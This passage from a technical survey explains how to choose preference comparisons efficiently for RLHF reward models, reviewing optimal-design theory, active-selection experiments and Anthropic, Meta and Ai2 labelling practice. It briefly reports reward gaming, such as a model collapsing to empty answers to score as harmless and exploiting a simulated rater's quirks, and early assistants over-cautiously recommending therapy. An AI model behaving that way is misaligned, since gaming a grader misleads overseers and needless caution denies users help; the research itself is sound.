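| Raters who prefer A | p(1 − p) | Labels needed to match one near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

A pair that splits raters 95 to 5 provides about a fifth as much information as a near-tie. The loss is modest for splits up to about 80 to 20, so a developer gains more from avoiding very lopsided pairs than from searching for perfect ties.

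Two nearly identical answers split raters evenly, but their z is close to zero, so the label provides almost no information. Scheid and colleagues point out that two excellent answers with similar features make a poor comparison for this reason. If the answers in one pair are four times as far apart as those in another, zz′ is 16 times as large. An 80 to 20 split between the distant answers then carries about ten times as much information as an even split between the similar ones.

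Close pairs may also be harder to judge, as trade-off questions are in surveys. The Bradley-Terry model allows for honest disagreement, but not for a rater who gets tired of a hard choice and guesses. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward difference by an attention factor β, which makes the information about that difference β²p(1 − p). At half the normal attention, a label on a near-tie carries a quarter of the usual information. If attention falls below about 0.44 on near-ties and stays at 1 on easy pairs, a label on a near-tie carries less information than one on a pair that splits raters 95 to 5. The developer can't detect inattention from one pair alone, because a true tie also produces an even split.

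### Fixing the plan before anyone labels

The weight p(1 − p) depends on θ, which nobody knows at the start, so a plan that uses the weight is only locally optimal. Two methods from 2024 avoid the problem by leaving the weight out.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) start with a pool of questions, each with two or more answers. Their algorithm assigns each question a share of the labels, choosing the shares that maximise the determinant of the sum of the zz′ matrices, weighted by those shares. The developer then draws questions using the shares as probabilities and never has to recalculate them. If a question has more than two answers, the rater ranks them all. Mukherjee and colleagues extended Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem to these ranked lists, showing that the plan also minimises the worst prediction uncertainty over all questions.

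A version of one of their examples shows the advantage over random selection. Suppose that in 1,999 of 2,000 pairs the answers differ only in length, and by the same amount, while in the last pair they differ only in politeness. A developer who picks 1,000 pairs at random to label has an even chance of learning nothing about politeness. The D-optimal plan gives the politeness pair half of the 1,000 labels. That makes sense only if those 500 labels are independent pieces of evidence, as the method assumes. They might be if 500 people gave them, but 500 labels from a model that returns the same verdict every time are no more informative than one.

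With d features and n labels, the largest squared prediction error is at most of order d²/n, with high probability. In tests on 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets, the design needed about 30 per cent as many labels as the closest competing methods to rank answers equally well. However, Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the labels from a fitted model of the kind their method assumes, so the assumption was bound to hold. They also compressed each question and each answer to ten numbers or fewer before computing the design.

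Scheid and colleagues' method also fixes the plan in advance. It guarantees that when the fitted reward model picks an answer to each prompt in the pool, the worst shortfall in true reward on any prompt shrinks in proportion to d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of labels. Scheid and colleagues also proved that no method can shrink it faster in the worst case.

The proof requires at least d² labels, where d is the number of features. Scheid and colleagues say datasets usually have 1,000 to 100,000 labels, which is enough for about 316 features at most. Gemma-7b has 3,072 features and would need 9.4 million labels. The constants are also large. With 36 features and 100,000 labels, the upper bound on the expected shortfall is about 11, although the paper's assumptions already cap it at 2. The lower bound is about 0.0002. The theorem therefore shows how the shortfall shrinks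 as labels accumulate, but a lab can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

### Using early labels, and choosing who gives them

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) point out in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a design that omits p(1 − p) is not necessarily optimal for the Bradley-Terry model. Their method collects some labels, estimates θ, calculates p for every pair from that estimate, and picks the pair that most increases the determinant. To save computing time, it can pick 50 or 100 pairs at once. They proved that as labels accumulate, the design approaches the D-optimal design for the true θ.

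Omitting the weight may matter less than it seems, because both fixed methods assume that θ and every answer's feature vector have length 1 or less. The reward difference then can't exceed 2, so no pair can split raters more unevenly than 88 to 12, and the weight stays between 0.105 and 0.25. This may be why Mukherjee and colleagues saw no benefit from a more adaptive design when each question had two answers. If many pairs in a pool split raters 99 to 1, the assumption would fail and the weight would be worth including.

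Liu and colleagues also choose the rater. They give each rater a reliability β for each topic, which enters the formula as attention did above, so the information is β²p(1 − p)zz′. On a near-tie, the most reliable rater is always the most informative. But when the rewards differ by 2, a rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 88 per cent of the time, which makes β²p(1 − p) equal to 0.105. A rater with β = 2 picks it 98 per cent of the time, and the value falls to 4 × 0.0177 = 0.071. Her choice is almost certain in advance, so it reveals less about the size of the difference than the first rater's occasional mistakes do. A lab that followed this reasoning would send close calls to its most reliable raters and some of the clear ones to less reliable ones.

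The theory treats these reliabilities as known. Liu and colleagues tested the method on prism-alignment, a public dataset. They sorted raters into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, then estimated the reliabilities from existing labels. A lab without such labels would have to collect them first. In one version of the test, the reward model trained with the full method picked answers that people had scored 69.7 on average, compared with 68.7 for random selection. Choosing only the raters gave 69.3 and choosing only the pairs gave 68.4, so choosing pairs alone did not help on this dataset.

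### Fixed features and a linear reward

These methods all treat the features as fixed, as does the more recent *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025). With fixed features, a developer can compute z once for each pair. But if she trains the whole reward model, the features change with every update, and her plan no longer matches the model she is fitting.

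The true reward may also not be a weighted sum of the features, and Liu and colleagues warn that the estimated rewards may then be biased. Extra labels would not remove that bias, just as extra runs did not correct the chemist's straight line. Their language-model test used 5,000 labels to estimate 3,072 weights, fewer than two labels per weight, which leaves little data for checking the weighted-sum assumption.

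To extend the method to a neural network, Liu and colleagues suggest replacing z with the gradient of the predicted reward difference, which measures how much that difference would change if each parameter changed slightly. This treats the network as linear in its parameters near their current estimates. For a large network, the developer would also need to approximate the information matrix, and Liu and colleagues have no proof that the resulting design works well.

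### Pairs with a clear winner

Even if every assumption holds, D- and G-optimal designs may provide the wrong kind of precision for ranking answers. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, observe that both criteria depend on the width of the uncertainty range around a reward difference, but not on where that range lies. To rank two answers, a developer only needs to know whether the difference is above or below zero.

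Suppose the estimated difference in quality is 4 ± 2 for one pair of answers and 0.1 ± 0.6 for another. A rule based on G-optimality selects the first pair for labeling next because its interval is wider. But that interval runs from 2 to 6, so it is already clear which answer is better, while the second runs from −0.5 to 0.7, so either answer could be better.

Including the weight p(1 − p) does not solve this. If each pair carries information about a different feature, a D-optimal plan gives them all equal numbers of labels, however clear the winners are. A G-optimal plan gives a 95 to 5 pair five times as many labels as a near-tie, because it takes that many to estimate both differences equally precisely. (The criteria disagree because the noise differs between pairs, the situation Wong had analysed.)

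Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule that subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of its interval and labels the pair with the highest result. The first pair above scores 2 − 4 = −2 and the second 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the second goes to a rater. They also propose a design that works in rounds and tries to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

z′H⁻¹z/(θ′z)²,

where H is the information matrix. G-optimality minimises the numerator alone. Dividing by the squared reward difference lowers the precision required for clear pairs. Zhao and Jun proved that the main term in the number of labels this design needs is close to the minimum for any method, provided that no pair is extremely lopsided. For the proof to hold, raters have to label the whole selected set a second time, because the confidence intervals are not valid for labels that influenced the selection.

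In theory, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule. Zhao and Jun consider d pairs that each carry information about a different feature. The reward difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs about d/ε² labels to identify every winner, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 labels and 200 labels.

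But about half of those 200 labels go to the last pair, in which only 52.5 per cent of raters would prefer the better answer. A developer who ranked that pair wrongly would lose very little. The greedy rule also concentrates labels on the close pairs, where raters are most likely to guess. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all the answers correctly, including those below the best one. That is a good reason to care about rankings in general, but a weaker reason to buy labels to settle near-ties.

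The greedy rule produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random selection, in a test on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The features came from a small Gemma model that was kept fixed. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved more slowly. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated difference started badly and later almost caught up. The greedy rule uses both the width of the interval and the estimated difference, which probably explains why it did well throughout.

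Zhao and Jun then had the trained reward models choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and used two other reward models to score the choices. The greedy rule scored higher on average than every alternative, but its lead over D-optimal selection was smaller than its lead over some of the others, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

### From a better reward model to better answers

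Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it, and the improvement can be small. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, the estimate of θ kept improving as labels accumulated, but the answers with the highest estimated reward did not get better. A reward model may greatly overrate an answer unlike any that raters have compared, and picking the highest score tends to select such an answer. Liu and colleagues therefore score each answer by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the labels, then pick the answer with the highest such score. With this rule, the answers did improve as they added labels.

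Another approach is online collection, in which the developer gathers labels on the current model's answers and chooses which answers to label so as to improve the next version. She then needs to know little about answers that no good version of the model would give. Many such methods rely on optimism, which means assuming that uncertain answers are good so that the model tries them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can fail when raters compare answers instead of scoring them individually.

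Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and X is better than Y and Z, which are equally bad. An existing algorithm called VPO measures uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline, which could be X. If nobody has compared X with the others yet, Y and Z both look promising, and the updated model almost always answers Y or Z. VPO takes both answers in each comparison from that model, so raters keep comparing Y with Z and don't discover that X is better. Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 16 per cent, this continues for e^R/2 rounds, where R is the largest possible reward divided by the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If R is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

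Two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, in effect compare each new answer with one from the original model. This can fail if the original model mostly gives terrible answers. Suppose its usual answer has a reward of 0 and two better candidates have rewards of 6 and 8. Raters would prefer either candidate to the usual answer more than 99.7 per cent of the time, so the weight of those comparisons, p(1 − p), is at most 0.0025. The developer needs a direct comparison of the two candidates, which has a weight of 0.105.

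Li and Yan therefore take one answer from the current version of the model and the other from the previous version. Both versions should improve over time, which keeps the comparisons informative. They proved that the method's total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, without the exponential delays described above. But their proof assumes a fixed list of answers and doesn't cover varying prompts, and its limit on the loss grows with the square of the list's length. A language model can write so many different answers that this limit is too large to be useful in practice.

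Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed an algorithm that chooses the policy, or way of behaving, with the highest sum of expected reward and expected information. The user sets a constant that determines how much the information counts. The algorithm is designed to learn only a simplified version of the environment, to avoid using labels on unimportant details. They proved a limit on its average loss over the situations the user considers possible at the start, so the guarantee depends on those initial beliefs.

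A method that aims at better behaviour can also use D-optimal design. The algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues draws a random θ from a distribution centred on the current estimate, trains one policy for that θ and another for the estimate, and pairs their behaviour. It stores these pairs unlabelled until labelling them all would raise the determinant of the information matrix by a set proportion. A greedy D-optimal search then looks for a smaller set of pairs whose labels would raise the determinant as much. Raters can judge the whole set in parallel, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

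The total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Any method with that guarantee may need about one label per round in the worst case, so the number of labels saved depends on the problem. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reported their saving from a simulation in which a cart had to balance a pole and a program computed the preferences from the task's true reward. The algorithm also has to train a new policy in every round. This is manageable in that simulation, but with a language model the extra training could cost more than the labels it saves.

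## What choosing comparisons gained in experiments with language models

Two studies tested active selection on language models under online collection, but their results are not directly comparable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm from Google DeepMind that needed less than a tenth as many labels as a conventional method. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long. The first figure combines the benefits of online collection and of choosing pairs, while the second study used online collection throughout and varied only the choice of pairs.

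### Sixteen answers and a hundred predictions

Asghari and colleagues started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. In place of human raters, they used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on human choices. They used it to score two answers, then drew the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the lower-scoring answer sometimes won.

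The algorithm handles 64 prompts at a time.

1. The current language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model with 100 extra "heads" (small networks, each started from different random weights) makes 100 predictions of how likely one answer is to beat the other in each pair.
3. For each prompt, the rater gets the pair whose 100 predictions vary most.
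4. The 64 labels update the reward model, which then updates the language model before the next batch.

Step 3 separates two kinds of close call. If half the heads give answer A a 90 per cent chance of winning and the other half give it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and the variance is 0.16. If all the heads give it 50 per cent, the average is the same but the variance is zero. A pair of the second kind looks like a true tie, and another label on it would change little. In one example, the task was to decide whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

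In each step, the language model trains on the pairs that the rater sees, on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and on similar pairs for another 64 prompts. Only the rater's pairs need labels. The training signal for each answer is its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. If an answer has an 80 per cent chance, it gets +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. With earlier online algorithms of this kind, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every signal, so that the two signals in a pair no longer sum to zero.

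### What the tenfold gain is made of

They compared four methods, all using the same simulated rater.

| Method | When the language model changes | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels are in | Two answers from the starting model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Two answers from the latest version |
| Online | After every 64 labels | A random two of 16 answers from the current version |
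| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The most uncertain pair of 16 answers from the current version |

The experiments compared methods by win rate, which is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000.

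This compares the last row of the table with the first. Only the difference between the last two rows shows what choosing pairs adds, and a developer who already collects labels online can't gain more than that. Asghari and colleagues plot all four curves and call both gains enormous, but they give a number only for the total. Savings in labels multiply, so a tenfold gain could combine a fivefold gain from online collection with a twofold gain from choosing pairs, or the other way round. Of the last two methods, the information-directed one also has a more elaborate reward model head, but that head did not improve the other methods, so most of the difference between the two probably comes from choosing pairs.

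The paper's best-known figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. They then extended both curves and found that a million labels with their algorithm should match a billion with the offline method. That is 5,000 times as many labels as they had training prompts.

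The projection is sensitive to small errors in b. For two such curves to stay equal, the offline method's labels must grow as a power of the other method's labels, and that power is the ratio of the two values of b. In the projection, the offline method's labels grow 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion, while the other method's grow 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, which implies a power of about 2.2. With a power of 2, the gain at a million labels would be 500-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and with a power of 1.8, it would be about 230-fold. All of these gains would be very large, but nobody has observed them.

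The tenfold gain was measured, but it depends on the simulated rater in two ways. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which the reward model also assumes. The same rater also produced both the labels and the final scores, so the win rate would rise if the language model learned to exploit the rater's quirks. Asghari and colleagues used a large model as the rater because they wanted its choices to be too complex for Gemma to copy easily. This makes the test more realistic but removes neither problem. They also say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

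### Random pairs against large margins

Oh and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. In its place, DPO uses an implied reward,

β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that it gave before this training, and β is a constant. An answer that has become more likely has a positive implied reward.

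In their online version of DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge labels some of the pairs, and the model updates. The random method chooses those pairs at random. The active method first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the model gives its own answers low probabilities on average. Among those prompts, it then chooses the pairs whose answers differ most in implied reward.

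The researchers trained three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and one of 7 billion on tasks testing harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following (with prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset). The judges included DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and models from the GPT-5 family. The researchers ran each combination three times and tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether the models were losing general ability.

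They report results for 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 points. The table shows some of the largest differences in each direction and the result for the full GPT-5 model.

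| Task and judge | Model | Random: win rate (change in accuracy) | Active: win rate (change in accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% (−9.6) | 75.9% (+0.1) |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% (−11.5) | 96.5% (−0.9) |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% (+0.5) | 66.4% (+0.7) |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% (−1.6) | 72.0% (−0.4) |
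| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% (+1.1) | 43.9% (−9.4) |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% (+0.1) | 49.0% (+0.1) |

The large falls in accuracy come from collapsed runs. The average loss of 9.6 points in the first row has a standard deviation of 15.9, roughly what one would see if one run in three lost nearly 30 points and the other two lost nothing. Oh and colleagues closely followed one collapse, in a Gemma-2B model with the Beaver judge. The model's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 70 per cent, perhaps because an empty answer is harmless.

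On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B collapsed with two of the four judges under random selection and with none under active selection. Oh and colleagues see this as the clearest benefit of active selection, which may make training more stable when the model is fragile. Of all 27 combinations, six had average losses of more than nine points under random selection, and three did under active selection. With only three runs per combination, this is weak evidence that active selection protects against large losses, and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both methods on UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge. In the 21 combinations where random selection had no such loss, active selection never led on win rate by more than two points.

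Active selection was also slow. One cycle of writing answers, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. These times don't include waiting for human raters. If raters needed an hour for each batch, the extra three minutes of computing would lengthen the cycle by only about 5 per cent.

### Two different rules

Oh and colleagues' result is consistent with the tenfold gain, since most of that gain may come from online collection. It seems to contradict the claim that choosing pairs adds an enormous gain of its own, but the two teams chose pairs in nearly opposite ways.

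The Google DeepMind rule selects pairs whose outcome the reward model can't predict, whereas the rule that Oh and colleagues tested selects pairs where the language model already implies a strong preference. The second rule can't distinguish between pairs at the start of training, because the model hasn't changed yet and every implied reward is zero. Later, the size of a DPO update depends on how wrong the model was. The update has a weight of 0.05 if the model gave the winner a 95 per cent chance, and 0.95 if it gave the winner 5 per cent. When the model's predictions are accurate, the average weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one of the two responses wins. This is 0.095 for a pair with a 95 per cent favourite and 0.5 for a tie. Selecting pairs with strong implied preferences therefore helps mainly when the model is often confidently wrong.

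Neither team tested D-optimal design. Google DeepMind's algorithm picks the best pair for each prompt separately, so the 64 pairs in a batch may carry much the same information. A determinant criterion would penalise that overlap. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active method and no models above 7 billion parameters. They think selection may help even less with stronger models, but that much larger ones could also behave differently.

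### Useful for the reward model or for the language model

A third study suggests that training methods matter too. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs, using the same prompts and judge for each. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open models from 12 families wrote answers, and a large language model served as the judge. The researchers then used each set of labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain in points over the untrained model on each kind of benchmark.

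| How the pair was chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both probably good (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
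| A large and a small model from one family | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

InfoMax is very similar to the Google DeepMind rule. Here it was three points worse than random selection for the language model but 1.9 points better for the reward model, just short of the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a real difference. This may explain why the Google DeepMind rule worked for Asghari and colleagues. Their algorithm uses the uncertain pairs mainly to improve the reward model, then trains the language model largely on pairs with a big predicted gap, which need no labels. DPO has to use the same labelled pairs for both purposes.

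Large gaps helped in this experiment but not in Oh and colleagues', probably because the gaps were different. Melikidze and colleagues estimated them with a reward model trained on the judge's labels, and their 30 models varied widely in quality. Oh and colleagues had only the implied rewards of a model comparing its own answers, and answers from the same model tend to be more alike.

Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs chosen with the two gap-seeking rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs. DRTS beat random selection on all four benchmarks, but more than half of its advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers. The reduction in data was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match a full set chosen without active selection. The advantage for the language model also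 depends on the training method, since random selection did much better with two alternatives to DPO when the dataset was large.

The method in the last row of the table pairs an answer from a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters with one from a model of 0.6 billion and labels the larger model's answer as better without using a judge. It produced the best language model on average, which is a problem for anyone hoping to save labels by choosing comparisons well. But it also produced by far the worst reward model, and it fell behind when the language model was trained with alternatives to DPO. All the answers in the experiment came from models other than the one being trained, so the experiment can't show how much selection adds under online collection.

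### Smaller effects elsewhere

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did collect comparisons online, in three rounds with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. They added a bonus to the DPO objective and did not change how pairs were chosen. The bonus uses the same measure of uncertainty as G-optimality and is larger for answers whose features past comparisons have covered poorly. After three rounds, the win rate over the starting model on prompts like those used in training was 74.1 per cent with the bonus and 72.5 per cent without it. On more general prompts, it was 92.8 per cent with the bonus and 91.2 per cent without it.

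Plain online DPO rose from 62.4 per cent after one round to 72.5 after three on the first set of prompts, a much larger gain than the 1.6 points from the bonus. Each round also added labels, so not all of that rise came from using newer answers. On the general prompts, the average reward was 0.21 when both answers in a pair came from the current model, compared with −2.63 when one came from the previous version and the other from the original model. This fits Li and Yan's warning about comparing new answers with a poor original.

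Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on programming problems, where the better program was the one that passed more tests. They used no rater or judge model, so the labels were more trustworthy than in most of these experiments. The model solved 18.8 per cent of medium problems with the bonus and 14.5 per cent without it. For hard problems, the figures were 9.7 and 8.7 per cent.

A developer can also choose prompts instead of pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, had a model write five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to predict how likely each answer was to beat each of the others. If the predictions are all near 50 per cent, the answers are about equally good and the model can learn little from the prompt. They trained on the half of the prompts with the most varied predictions, and separately on a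 random half. Across two models, two datasets and three measures, training on the selected half scored between 0 and 3.4 points higher, averaging 1.6.

Guo and colleagues also report that training on the top 10 per cent of prompts gave a win rate of 37.0 per cent, against a peak of 36.5 per cent for the full UltraFeedback set. They did not train on a random 10 per cent, so the result may mean only that most of the dataset was redundant. UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI model, although they describe them as human.

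### Labels from people

The human labels in these experiments have mostly come from existing public datasets. A researcher hides the labels and reveals each one when the algorithm selects that comparison. This tests selection against real human judgements, but only on answers that somebody chose to have labelled years earlier, so it can't reproduce online collection.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) used two such datasets and found that its selection method led to answers with higher average reward than random selection did, across several models. The method needs extra computing to calculate gradients, which the paper justifies by arguing that good human labels usually cost far more. Zhao and Jun also tested their greedy rule on stored human labels, and they kept the features fixed so that changes in them would not obscure the differences between selection rules.

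*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives a reason for caution about simulated raters, although it tested simulated control tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, and not language models. Its main experiments used artificial labels that always favoured the attempt with the higher true reward, and its active method did as well as or better than other algorithms in most tasks. With labels from a crowd of people, no active method beat its random counterpart, and none of the methods learned the preferences well. The paper suggests that the crowd probably held several conflicting sets of preferences, which a single reward model struggles to represent.

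## How AI labs collect preference data

The human labels that Zhao and Jun used to test their greedy rule came from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected them. A worker typed any request, saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two.

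### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic changed the source of the answers twice during the project.

| Stage | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several answers (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
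| Online | Models trained with RLHF, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The reasoning behind the online stage resembles Box's. A reward model is less reliable on very good answers because the early data contains few of them, and a better language model writes such answers more often. Anthropic therefore had people label its newest models' answers, refitted the reward model, trained new language models and repeated the cycle. The chemist moved towards better settings in a similar way, but she calculated where to put her runs, whereas Anthropic's workers compared whatever answers their own requests produced.

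To test the online data, Bai and colleagues trained two models on datasets of equal size, one with about 44,000 base comparisons and the other with about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on data from every stage. Some of that gain may have come from better workers, since Bai and colleagues thought worker quality had probably improved during the project.

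Accuracy falls across the stages in the table, so later pairs were harder to predict. If every pair within a stage were equally lopsided and the reward model always picked the favourite, the weight p(1 − p) would rise from 0.19 in the first stage to 0.22 in the last, only about 15 per cent more information per label. The online data probably helped mostly because raters saw better answers, and only a little because the pairs were more evenly matched.

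The harmlessness data had a gap that more labels of the same kind would not have filled. Workers picked the more harmful answer at every turn, so the conversations got steadily worse. After the first turn, the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Some early models learned to respond to anything sensitive in the same exaggerated way, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers pick the better answer instead.

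### Meta's Llama models

Meta collected far more comparisons for Llama 2, its openly released family of models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly as many as the seven public datasets it lists combined. Meta collected them in weekly batches. Annotators wrote prompts, and two versions of the model answered each one, using different randomness settings to make the answers more varied. The annotators then chose the better answer and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or only negligibly better.

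Meta collected new comparisons before each round of training because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the language model starts to write different kinds of answers. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 per cent of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7 per cent of the "negligibly better" ones. Touvron and colleagues thought accuracy on the clear cases mattered most for improving the chat model. Accuracy was still rising as they added data, so Meta could expect to improve its reward model just by buying more comparisons.

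*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar procedure, which Meta ran for six rounds. Two different models answered each prompt, and annotators compared the answers on a four-level scale. General English made up 82 per cent of the comparisons, coding 7 per cent, reasoning and tools 6 per cent and other languages 5 per cent, but the paper does not give the total. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex in areas where the model lagged. Annotators could also edit the answer they preferred. The edited answer ranks above the original version, which ranks above the rejected answer, so a single task yields three ordered pairs.

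Meta then discarded every pair in the lower two levels of the scale. This is almost the opposite of favouring near-ties, which would be the better choice under the Bradley-Terry calculation if other things are equal. Discarding them is easier to defend if they were mostly pairs of similar answers, or if annotators were guessing. Touvron and colleagues had found that annotators agreed with each other less on such pairs.

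Dropping near-ties can also make a reward model overconfident. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 60 prefer A, but only 40 of them have a strong preference, 30 for A and 10 for B. A reward model trained on only those 40 comparisons learns that 75 per cent of people prefer A. This may not matter much to a developer who mainly wants the language model to avoid clearly worse answers.

Anthropic and Meta both did a good deal of informal design. They showed raters answers from several models to get more variety, collected labels on recent models and, in Meta's case, directed effort to weak areas. Neither describes choosing comparisons by D-optimality, expected information or any similar criterion. Anthropic used a score to pick answers in its second stage, but the score measured how good an answer was, not how informative a label on it would be. Meta's rule for near-ties applied only after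 annotators had labeled the comparisons.

### Pairs that no human judged

By the end of 2022, Anthropic had started to replace some human comparisons with feedback from a model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) still used human judgements of helpfulness but relied on model feedback to make the assistant harmless.

Recent practice is easiest to check at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training recipes in detail. *Tulu 3* (2024) set out three steps: training on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), follows the same order. The institute trained the chat version of Olmo 3 on about 260,000 preference pairs, without using human comparisons to decide which answer in a pair was better.

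*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how these pairs were made. For 125,000 of them, the developers simply labelled a large Qwen model's answer as better than a tiny one's. Melikidze and colleagues got their best language model using the same rule. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the last 10,000 came from artificial conversations of several turns.

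The Olmo developers first tried to improve their older preference data by using newer models to write the answers and a better judge to compare them. This brought no gain, probably because nearly all the answers were now good and the preferred and rejected ones were too alike. The developers then deliberately made the rejected answers worse. The table gives the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter development model after training on each kind of data.

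| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous Olmo model | 55.5 |
| Better judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always the loser | 57.4 |
| Large model's answer over the small model's, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair combined | 60.4 |

To decide which prompts to include, the developers began with 100,000 prompts drawn almost uniformly at random, which they describe as a strong baseline. They then replaced half of that mix with prompts from a single domain, such as code, testing one domain at a time. This is close to one-factor-at-a-time experimentation, and some of the results were hard to interpret. For example, adding code prompts led to worse scores on code. The developers then built nine mixes from these results and their own intuition, and trained on each.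 These mixes beat the random baseline, and the developers kept the best one.

A statistician would treat each domain's share as a factor and would probably vary several shares at once and fit a response surface, or leave the search to a program such as Ax. The Olmo developers also found that two benchmarks stopped improving or got worse beyond 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, so they tuned the size of the dataset too, even though extra pairs cost little to produce.

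### Checkable tasks and written rubrics

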